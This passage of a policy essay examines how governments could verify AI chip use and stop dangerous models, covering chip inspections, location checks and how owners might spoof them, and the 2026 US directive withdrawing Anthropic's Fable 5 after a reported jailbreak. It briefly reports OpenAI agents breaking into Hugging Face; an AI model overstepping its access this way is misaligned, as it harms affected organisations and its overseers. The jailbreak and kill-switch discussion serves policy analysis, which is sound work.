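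The records become unreliable after the first sale. Chips pass from a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world, and smugglers forge documents. Avellar and Grunewald point out that American export rules don't generally require owners to keep inventory logs. Only data centres with "validated" status have to keep them and report twice a year.

Inspectors must check the chips in person. Before a visit, the company sends them its export licence, a plan of the racks and a list of serial numbers. The inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list, check that the machines work, take photographs and report any discrepancies.

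Inspectors may need to check only a small sample. Suppose the owner of 10,000 chips has secretly sold 1,000 of them. Each chip chosen at random has a 90 per cent chance of still being there, so if inspectors check 44 chips, the chance that they find them all is 0.9^44, or about 1 per cent. They would need a sample of about 450 to be equally sure of catching an owner who had sold only 100.

Inspectors also have to be sure that the chips they see are real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged trick, according to Avellar and Grunewald, was to fill the racks with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant is said to have posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

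Video inspection is cheaper, but AI can now fake a live feed. An auditor can make this harder by directing staff around the building and giving them unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald also propose requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, and recalling 44 chips from a cluster of 10,000 would be a modest burden, since a data centre of that size replaces about that many each year at the fault rate they cite.

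### How arms inspectors protect secrets

Companies and governments let arms inspectors into sensitive sites under rules known as managed access. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. Inspectors can set their instruments to search only for those chemicals, so they don't learn a company's recipes. In exchange, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is legal.

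Managed access has been tested far less in challenge inspections than in routine ones. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the compromise would work against a government with something to hide.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks declared nuclear material against a facility's accounts, seals containers and leaves cameras running between visits. Its early system concentrated on declared facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. The IAEA then began to assess each state as a whole, using a much wider range of information. A protocol adopted in 1997 gives inspectors access to more places and allows for managed access to protect commercial secrets and knowledge that would help somebody build a bomb.

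An inspector at an AI data centre could work in much the same way, counting racks while the operator hides screens and customers' names. Such managed access protects secrets well but doesn't reveal how the owner uses the chips, because a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. A chemical sample, by contrast, can show what a factory has been making. Iraq's example also suggests that inspectors who visit only declared clusters will miss hidden ones, and that looking for those will take more information about more people.

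### Warrants for businesses and homes

American law sets looser rules for routine safety inspections than for police searches. The police generally need a warrant to search a home for evidence of a crime, and a judge will grant one only if there is probable cause to believe the evidence is there. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that a housing inspector also needs a warrant if the occupier refuses entry, but that a judge can issue it under a reasonable general plan for inspecting the area, without any suspicion of that occupier. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court took the same approach to workplace safety inspections.

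In "closely regulated" industries, inspectors don't need a warrant if a statute limits the time, place and scope of their visits. The Supreme Court said in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, and held that they must have a chance to contest a demand for their guest lists before complying. Congress could try to add AI data centres to the list, but it has little need to, because warrants based on a neutral plan would already allow random inspections.

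When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it set different warrant requirements for routine and challenge inspections. If an owner refuses a routine inspection of a declared facility, officials need only an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant and probable cause. An AI rule could copy this division, allowing easy access to declared clusters but requiring a criminal warrant and probable cause to search the garage of someone suspected of hiding chips there.

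In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspecting a scrapyard without a warrant found stolen vehicles, and the Court accepted the evidence. Warrantless chip inspections carry a similar danger, because inspectors could report signs of unrelated offences. Legislators who don't want this have to rule it out in the statute, because the Constitution may not prohibit it.

### Checking who rents the chips

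A company can train a model on rented chips, so a registry of chip owners doesn't show who is using the chips. In a customer check, the cloud provider finds out who the customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the computing for. The provider then adds up the customer's chip-hours and raises a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. Ansari describes a version in which the provider never looks at the customer's data or code and uses only the chip-hours it already counts for billing.

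A US Commerce Department rule introduced on 19 November 2026 makes such checks hard to avoid for data centres using American AI chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 H100s. Suppliers should keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

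The rule depends on who owns the customer, so it wouldn't flag an American company training a dangerous model. Its legal basis is also doubtful. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules. It had also supported a bill that would have given it the missing authority. Even if the aim is reasonable, an agency that stretches its powers to check on computing customers weakens the case for relying on legal limits.

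Customers can evade a threshold by splitting their work among providers. Ansari cites a calculation that somebody could disguise the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 jobs of about 10^22 FLOP each. Providers could catch this by pooling their records, but that would create a central list of who rents computing power and how much.

The Constitution gives those customers little protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have no Fourth Amendment claim to the records their bank keeps about them, and the government later used similar reasoning to defend its bulk collection of telephone records. The Court made an exception for mobile phone location histories in 2018, but it hasn't extended that exception to cloud accounts. It would therefore be better for providers to keep their own records and report only customers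 near the threshold, even though this would miss some divided training runs.

### Checking where a chip is

Many of the chips that inspectors look for have been smuggled. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports shipments ranging from a handful of chips to 10,000, often through shell companies that then disappear. A location check can expose a smuggled chip without a visit:

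1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server sends a chip a message and gets the reply after *t* seconds, the chip can be no more than 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip from a server there takes at least 26 milliseconds. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, and with several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

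The method is better at disproving a false location than at finding the true one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested it on rented cloud chips. One of the 169 measuring points that responded gave a physically impossible time because its operator had registered the wrong location. The researchers could discard that result because the other points contradicted it, but with fewer measuring points, an honest owner might have been accused.

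Avellar and Grunewald expect a network of landmark servers to cost between US$2.5 million and US$12.5 million a year, which is small for a chip maker. They also note that an owner can defeat the location check by slowing the replies to hide where the chip is, or by using unusually fast private lines to make it seem closer, and that a hacker who controls a landmark can falsify the times. The check also doesn't work on a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has to be running and online to reply.

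Nvidia already has a commercial system, Fleet Intelligence. Its software sends data from the owner's chips to a service that Nvidia runs and can cryptographically confirm the identity of newer chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centres. By early November 2026, the company required it of cloud providers in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported. On 30 November, it extended the requirement to all non-American neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

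The system covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but Nvidia hasn't explained what happens to customers who don't comply. In less than a year, the company turned a voluntary management tool into a compulsory tracking tool, though no law required it to. This is a good example of function creep, the use of a power or of data for a new purpose, but a narrow one, since the data are about companies' machines.

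### The Chip Security Act

Legislation would give such checks a firmer basis. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026. That version didn't require location trackers or remote shut-off switches, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), says exporters might use on-site audits, legal attestations or trackers. The office expects the bill to require only ten more officials, at a cost of US$12 million by 2031. With so few officials, companies would do most of the checking.

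Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Senate put the act into its version of the annual defence bill. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, the last senator whose approval the negotiators needed agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

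That choice matters under the proportionality test. If regular stocktaking prevents smuggling as well as tracking does, an exporter can comply without building a device that reports on its customers. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but that argument became harder to make after Nvidia imposed tracking on its own customers.

Another bill, which the Senate passed unanimously in May, relies on people instead of devices. It would reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblowing and staff interviews the methods closest to being ready, since they need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on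 how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Measuring what the chips do

None of this shows what a chip is computing. Researchers are working on devices that would, and they can put them in three places:

- **Around the chip.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second "guarantee" processor, which keeps a record of the work and signs it. The processors could combine their records into a statement that a model took less than a set number of operations, without giving the exact number. If somebody opens the enclosure, it wipes the signing key and can also destroy the chip.
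- **On the network.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster for later checking. So far it is a schematic design, and it does nothing about clusters that nobody has declared.
- **At the power supply.** *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses laboratory measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 draws. The recordings include training hidden inside a workload that the owner has declared as something else, which is how a cheat would probably do it.

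Ansari found no working prototype of a counter secure enough for governance. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. A chokepoint on chips might remain effective against small clusters for only about as long as those two periods combined, so the counters could come too late for some of the dangers they are meant for.

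Inspectors also need very precise measurements to enforce a low limit. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, for a total of about 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors can measure that total only to within 10 per cent, the owner could hide 10^24 operations, the size of the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. The same measurement would be precise enough to enforce California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

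### Proof without disclosure

Ideally, a developer would prove that it had kept the rule and reveal nothing else. The most practical proposal, called proof of training, doesn't quite achieve this:

1. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model during training and calculates a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the copy.
2. It gives the hashes to the inspector, who can't reconstruct the model from them.
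3. The inspector later chooses some stretches of the training at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats each stretch from one saved copy to the next and checks that the hashes match.

That computer has to handle the real model and data, so the secrets are only as safe as the computer. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more, would avoid this risk, but Ansari reports that it takes too much computing to be practical for large training runs. A proof about a declared run also wouldn't rule out a second, undeclared one, so inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chips.

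Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure secret weapons material inside a container and show only a green or a red light. They built prototypes but never put the system into use. With any such device, the owner must be confident that it will not leak secrets, and the inspector must be confident that the owner has not rigged it.

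### Turning the tools to censorship

A government could use tools like these to control what people say with computers. Ansari collects warnings that oppressive officials could abuse chip registries, and that central control of computing could help large AI companies suppress academic and open-source research. Hardware that examines the work itself is the most dangerous. A guarantee processor could confirm what data a developer used, so a censor could demand proof that a model had not been trained on a banned newspaper. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counts updatable checks as an advantage because AI changes quickly, but a censor could also use updates to change what the hardware checks.

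Designers have suggested several protections. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that such devices could make oversight more private and let several countries share it. One proposal would require all or most of a group of governments to approve certain actions. Nobody has built this, or settled who would belong to the group and what would happen if a member didn't respond. It would also protect a country from a foreign shut-off better than it would protect citizens from their own government, because governments that dislike the same kinds of speech could agree to restrict it.

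Publishing the hardware's design would let outsiders look for hidden functions, but they would also need to know that the factory had followed the design. Baker and colleagues list comparing a finished chip with its published plans as an unsolved problem. Someone who added a hidden function at the factory could compromise every chip in a production run. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which protects ordinary users as long as nobody lowers that threshold.

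The simplest protection is to keep checking separate from enforcement. Most location systems only report, and leave a regulator or an exporter to act. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a chip that would check whether it is in an authorised region and act against the device if it isn't. This would be quicker against smugglers, but if the chip was in error, its owner would lose the use of it before anyone heard an appeal. If the device can only send a report, officials still have to justify what they do next, and a court has a chance to stop them.

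## Giving an authority the power to stop an AI model

Location checks and chip registries only let officials see what is happening. Stopping a dangerous model also requires the legal power to make its developer switch it off. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already on sale. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, so officials used an export law.

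### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May. He dropped the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Accounts of what the draft contained conflict. It would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes it as nearly identical to the order Trump signed on 2 June.

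That was Executive Order 14409, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities by the start of August:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark.
2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
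3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this doesn't stop a department from requiring a licence under another law, and section 5 preserves departments' existing powers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray thought the order still had mandatory implications because of the institutions it created.

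### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Fable was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened the next day. An official said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government had called at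 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and refused to give details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and announced the shutdown that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

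On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

### The government's reasons and the company's

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* notes that he didn't mention cybersecurity or Jassy's warning.

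Other officials talked about the jailbreak. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote on X that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* adds that a Chinese group had reportedly got access to the model. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. That charge is weak, because the voluntary framework didn't exist yet.

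The government had a serious argument for acting quickly. Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. An official who hears from a credible source that those safeguards have failed can't tell at first how badly. Anthropic had also admitted that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

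Anthropic disputed that this was a jailbreak, saying it consisted essentially of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do this too. The company also says the government tested Fable before its release and explicitly approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

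Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the jailbreak harmless. But anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, because the other models were publicly available. The government hasn't published a technical case of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked about that evaluation, he referred to the department's testing centre, CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

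On this evidence the shutdown was probably a false alarm. It did lead to a better classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Zvi warns in *The Once And Future Fable #2* against assuming that the company will be right next time too. One day a developer will probably insist that a dangerous model is safe, and a power to stop models has to work then too.

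### The directive and the five marks

The directive fails the requirement of a general rule because it was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters about chip exports to particular Chinese customers but had never sent one this broad. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, so many people suspected a political motive. Nobody has proved one, but a rule that applied to every model with the same abilities would have given less cause for suspicion.

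In his letter, Lutnick gave Anthropic a legal ground but no technical facts, and he gave the public neither. His colleagues gave a different ground in public, and a company can't respond properly if it doesn't know which charge to answer.

Lutnick's letter was subject to almost no independent review. Kessler said that no other department had to approve it and that none had formally reviewed it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Lutnick relied on, exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of American government agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that he had exceeded his powers. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how people use these models, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of the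 law. But a lawsuit could easily have outlasted the shutdown, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying.

In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether he had followed the public-notice procedure in the 2018 act, whether his staff had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. A well-drafted statute would settle most of these questions in advance.

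The directive does better on revocability, since Lutnick withdrew it within three weeks and the models became available again. But DW reported that he did so in return for promises. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Those promises may be sensible, but the company made them while its best products were off the market, and they still apply now that the order is gone.

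Only one company had to obey the directive, but by Anthropic's figures, hundreds of millions of customers lost access to Fable. Because the order depended on nationality, the company would have had to check every user's identity to keep serving Americans. A rule about which models may run doesn't require a developer to know who its users are, so it is much better for privacy than a rule about who may use a model.

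### A licence that no law requires

Critics say the United States now has de facto licensing, meaning no law requires approval but developers don't dare release a model without it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, makes this case in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. Officials had said in June that review was voluntary, and Ball thinks Anthropic was naive to believe them while it was feuding with the administration.

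Kessler's testimony supports Ball's view. When asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path set out in the order. A developer that hears this from the head of the export-control bureau has good reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

By 13 October the administration hadn't published the review framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, says it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether developers could still share their models with foreign governments. The last point could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

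There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because developers who knew the questions on the NSA's benchmark could train their models to pass it, and a list of worrying abilities might help attackers. But an examiner can keep the questions secret and still publish the pass mark, the timetable and the procedure for appeals. The executive order gives developers no right to any of these, because section 5(c) rules out any legal claim based on the order.

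People who oppose licensing can draw the opposite lesson from June. The directive's doubtful legal basis may have encouraged the government to settle. With a clear statutory power, Lutnick might have kept the models offline for much longer. So a law that authorises officials to stop a model makes both justified and wrongful orders harder to overturn, unless it also gives developers a way to challenge them. Without such a law, though, officials can still stop models by stretching powers that Congress granted for something else.

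### How other regulators stop a product

Ball imagines a United States with a large drug industry and no Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company announces a cancer cure that is lethal at a slightly higher dose. Officials offer companies a voluntary safety review, but this one skips it, and a few patients end up in hospital. The government then bans the drug indefinitely, and nobody knows whether it wants the company to make the drug safer or to apologize.

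The real FDA can also keep a drug off the market, but Ball stresses that it has to work within a statute. The statute lists the grounds for refusal, officials have to explain in writing what is wrong, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Ball wants Congress to pass a law that restrains officials as well as companies, perhaps with private evaluators under public supervision, but he says he isn't proposing an "FDA for AI".

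| Regulator | Approval before release | How it can act in an emergency | How a company can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug regulator | Yes | The health secretary can suspend approval at once if a drug is an "imminent hazard" | Expedited hearing, then the courts |
| US aviation regulator | Yes | It can suspend a certificate immediately | A separate board reviews within five days whether there is an emergency, and the whole case within 60 |
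| European Commission, general-purpose AI | No | It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Normally a hearing, then the EU courts |
| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | Officially no | It sent a private letter that took effect immediately | Negotiation, or a lawsuit with limited grounds |

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a closer precedent than those over drugs or aircraft because they cover the same kind of product and the developer needs no permission to release it. But Article 93 allows the Commission to act where "necessary and appropriate", which is an imprecise standard, so the developer's protection comes mainly from the hearing and the courts.

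Aviation shows that a regulator can be strict and still follow good procedure. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator grounded the aircraft without waiting for a hearing. It published the order and its reasons, and applied it to every American airline that flew the model. The aircraft didn't carry American passengers again for more than a year and a half, a far longer stoppage than Fable's but one much easier to defend.

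Engineers can usually say what caused a plane crash and whether a repair fixes it, but nobody can yet prove that an AI model is safe from jailbreaks, which would make this part of an AI regulator's job harder. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to them. If a regulator had to withdraw a model after a single jailbreak, no frontier model could stay on the market.

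Anthropic is therefore drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score very low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. A regulator could adopt a scale like this but would need to check the scores itself.

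### Acting before the hearing

A few invented numbers show when it makes sense to stop a model first and argue later. Suppose that officials hear of a jailbreak and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is serious. If it is serious, there is a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody uses it to cause $20 billion of damage. Leaving the model online then has an expected cost of

0.10 × 0.01 × $20 billion = $20 million a day.

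If switching the model off costs its users and developer $10 million a day, officials should switch it off. But suppose they test it for three days, find that older models can do the same things, and lower their estimate of the chance that the jailbreak is serious to 1 per cent. The expected cost of leaving the model on falls to $2 million a day, so they should turn it back on. The two costs are equal when the chance is 5 per cent.

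The case for acting without a hearing therefore weakens as officials learn more, unless the tests confirm the danger. A statute could let officials halt a model for a few days on credible evidence, then require them to convince an independent panel that the halt should continue. Anthropic says its first response, on 12 June, included the comparison with other models. An independent laboratory with access to the Amazon report could probably have checked that comparison within days, long before the controls ended.

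If officials can cite human extinction, the calculation would let them keep a model offline forever on almost no evidence. It also leaves out the harm officials could do by misusing this power. For both reasons, the panel needs to judge the evidence for a danger as well as the size of the danger.

### The proposals in Congress

Amodei proposed a testing law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. An approved outside evaluator would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk from one of these dangers. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He runs Anthropic, which the law would regulate, and he says the company will provide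 substantial financial backing for the proposal.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Which models | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's testing law | The government, after outside tests | Those above a compute threshold | Published by Anthropic in 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of Homeland Security | Those from large developers that cost over $100 million in computing to train | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
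| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | "Advanced" models sold in the US | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Senate negotiators' bill | The federal government | Still under discussion | In negotiation in mid-September |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the secretary could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would also require companies to report incidents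 and allow for a graduated response. A graduated response is an improvement on what happened in June, when Anthropic had to withdraw everything because no smaller step would have let it comply.

The bill covers developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Channel 24's *Смертельна кнопка для нейромереж*. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that fines would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. One with $50 billion takes in $137 million a day and could ignore the order for weeks. A fine based on turnover, like the EU's, would treat them more equally.

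In Reason, Adam Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, doubts that the government could use such a switch in time to stop a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports him, since even OpenAI's managers misread the warnings. But an outside authority that received a prompt report might have had time to act over the six days. Thierer also expects companies to do only the legal minimum. This is a good argument for regular outside tests, because a working switch is weak evidence that a model is safe.

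Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a switch but would leave its use to the company. Rand Paul blocked his attempt to speed the bill through the Senate, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. A threshold like the one in Lieu and Moran's bill would exempt most doctors. Kennedy's approach gives officials no new power to abuse, but it relies on the developer to recognise the emergency.

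*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in mid-September Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The override could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now if Congress replaced the Californian and Illinois laws with a federal power that a later administration declined to use. For civil liberties, the most important detail is whether a company can quickly challenge a blocking order in a court that can see the classified evidence.

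Some people want a new cabinet-level agency for AI safety. It could attract expert staff and would have more influence than an office deep inside the Commerce Department. But it wouldn't be independent. Its head would be a cabinet secretary, like the official who issued the June directive, and the president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time.

These powers would do little about a model whose weights are already public, because no company can switch off the copies. A power to block releases also would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though a shutdown power that covered a developer's unreleased systems could have.

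### Censorship

Sacks has predicted that a government that approves models will use that power to censor them. Millions of people now get their information from a few AI systems. An official who can delay a model for safety reasons could also let its developer know that the model's answers about immigration or the president are a problem. This fear is justified, though it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's defence of the June directive. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", which already requires officials to judge models' answers. A licence would extend the same kind of judgement beyond government purchases to every customer.

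Amodei proposes limiting the blocking power to four dangers, none of which is about opinions. Congress could go further and forbid officials to consider a model's political or factual statements. These limits would work fairly well against a formal order, because a judge could compare the stated reason with the list. They would work less well against hints, because a company that needs approval for its next model has good reason to please the officials who grant it, and nobody can appeal against a hint. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not pressure companies into punishing somebody else's speech, but the victim has to find out about the pressure and prove it.

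Two further rules would limit informal pressure on developers. Approval could be automatic unless the authority objected within 30 days, so officials couldn't punish a company merely by delaying. Officials could also be required to publish a record of every contact with a developer during the review, which would make it riskier for them to drop hints. Some informal pressure would probably remain, as it does with broadcasters, whose licences also depend on the government.

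### Vague terms

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a government could use them against any model it dislikes. It might label a model that criticises its economic policy a threat of mass manipulation, and one that refuses to help with surveillance a threat to national security. The June directive illustrates this problem. Congress passed the 2018 act with exports in mind, and eight years later Lutnick used phrases about military intelligence to withdraw a chatbot from American customers.

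Legislators can write narrower definitions. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. An official would find it difficult to use that definition to stop a model because of a rude answer about tariffs.

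But even with precise numbers, somebody still has to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable", and Amodei's proposal depends on a judgement about what is "unacceptable". A list of four dangers may also omit a fifth, so legislators will be tempted to add a general clause, which would bring back Patel's problem. Making officials ask Congress for each addition would be safer, although Congress is slow. Amodei expects that stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

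Definitions therefore address Patel's objection only if someone independent of the regulator applies them. A judge can hold officials to a clear definition, but if only the regulator interprets a term, even a precise one, its meaning may gradually shift to suit the regulator's needs.

### Regulatory capture

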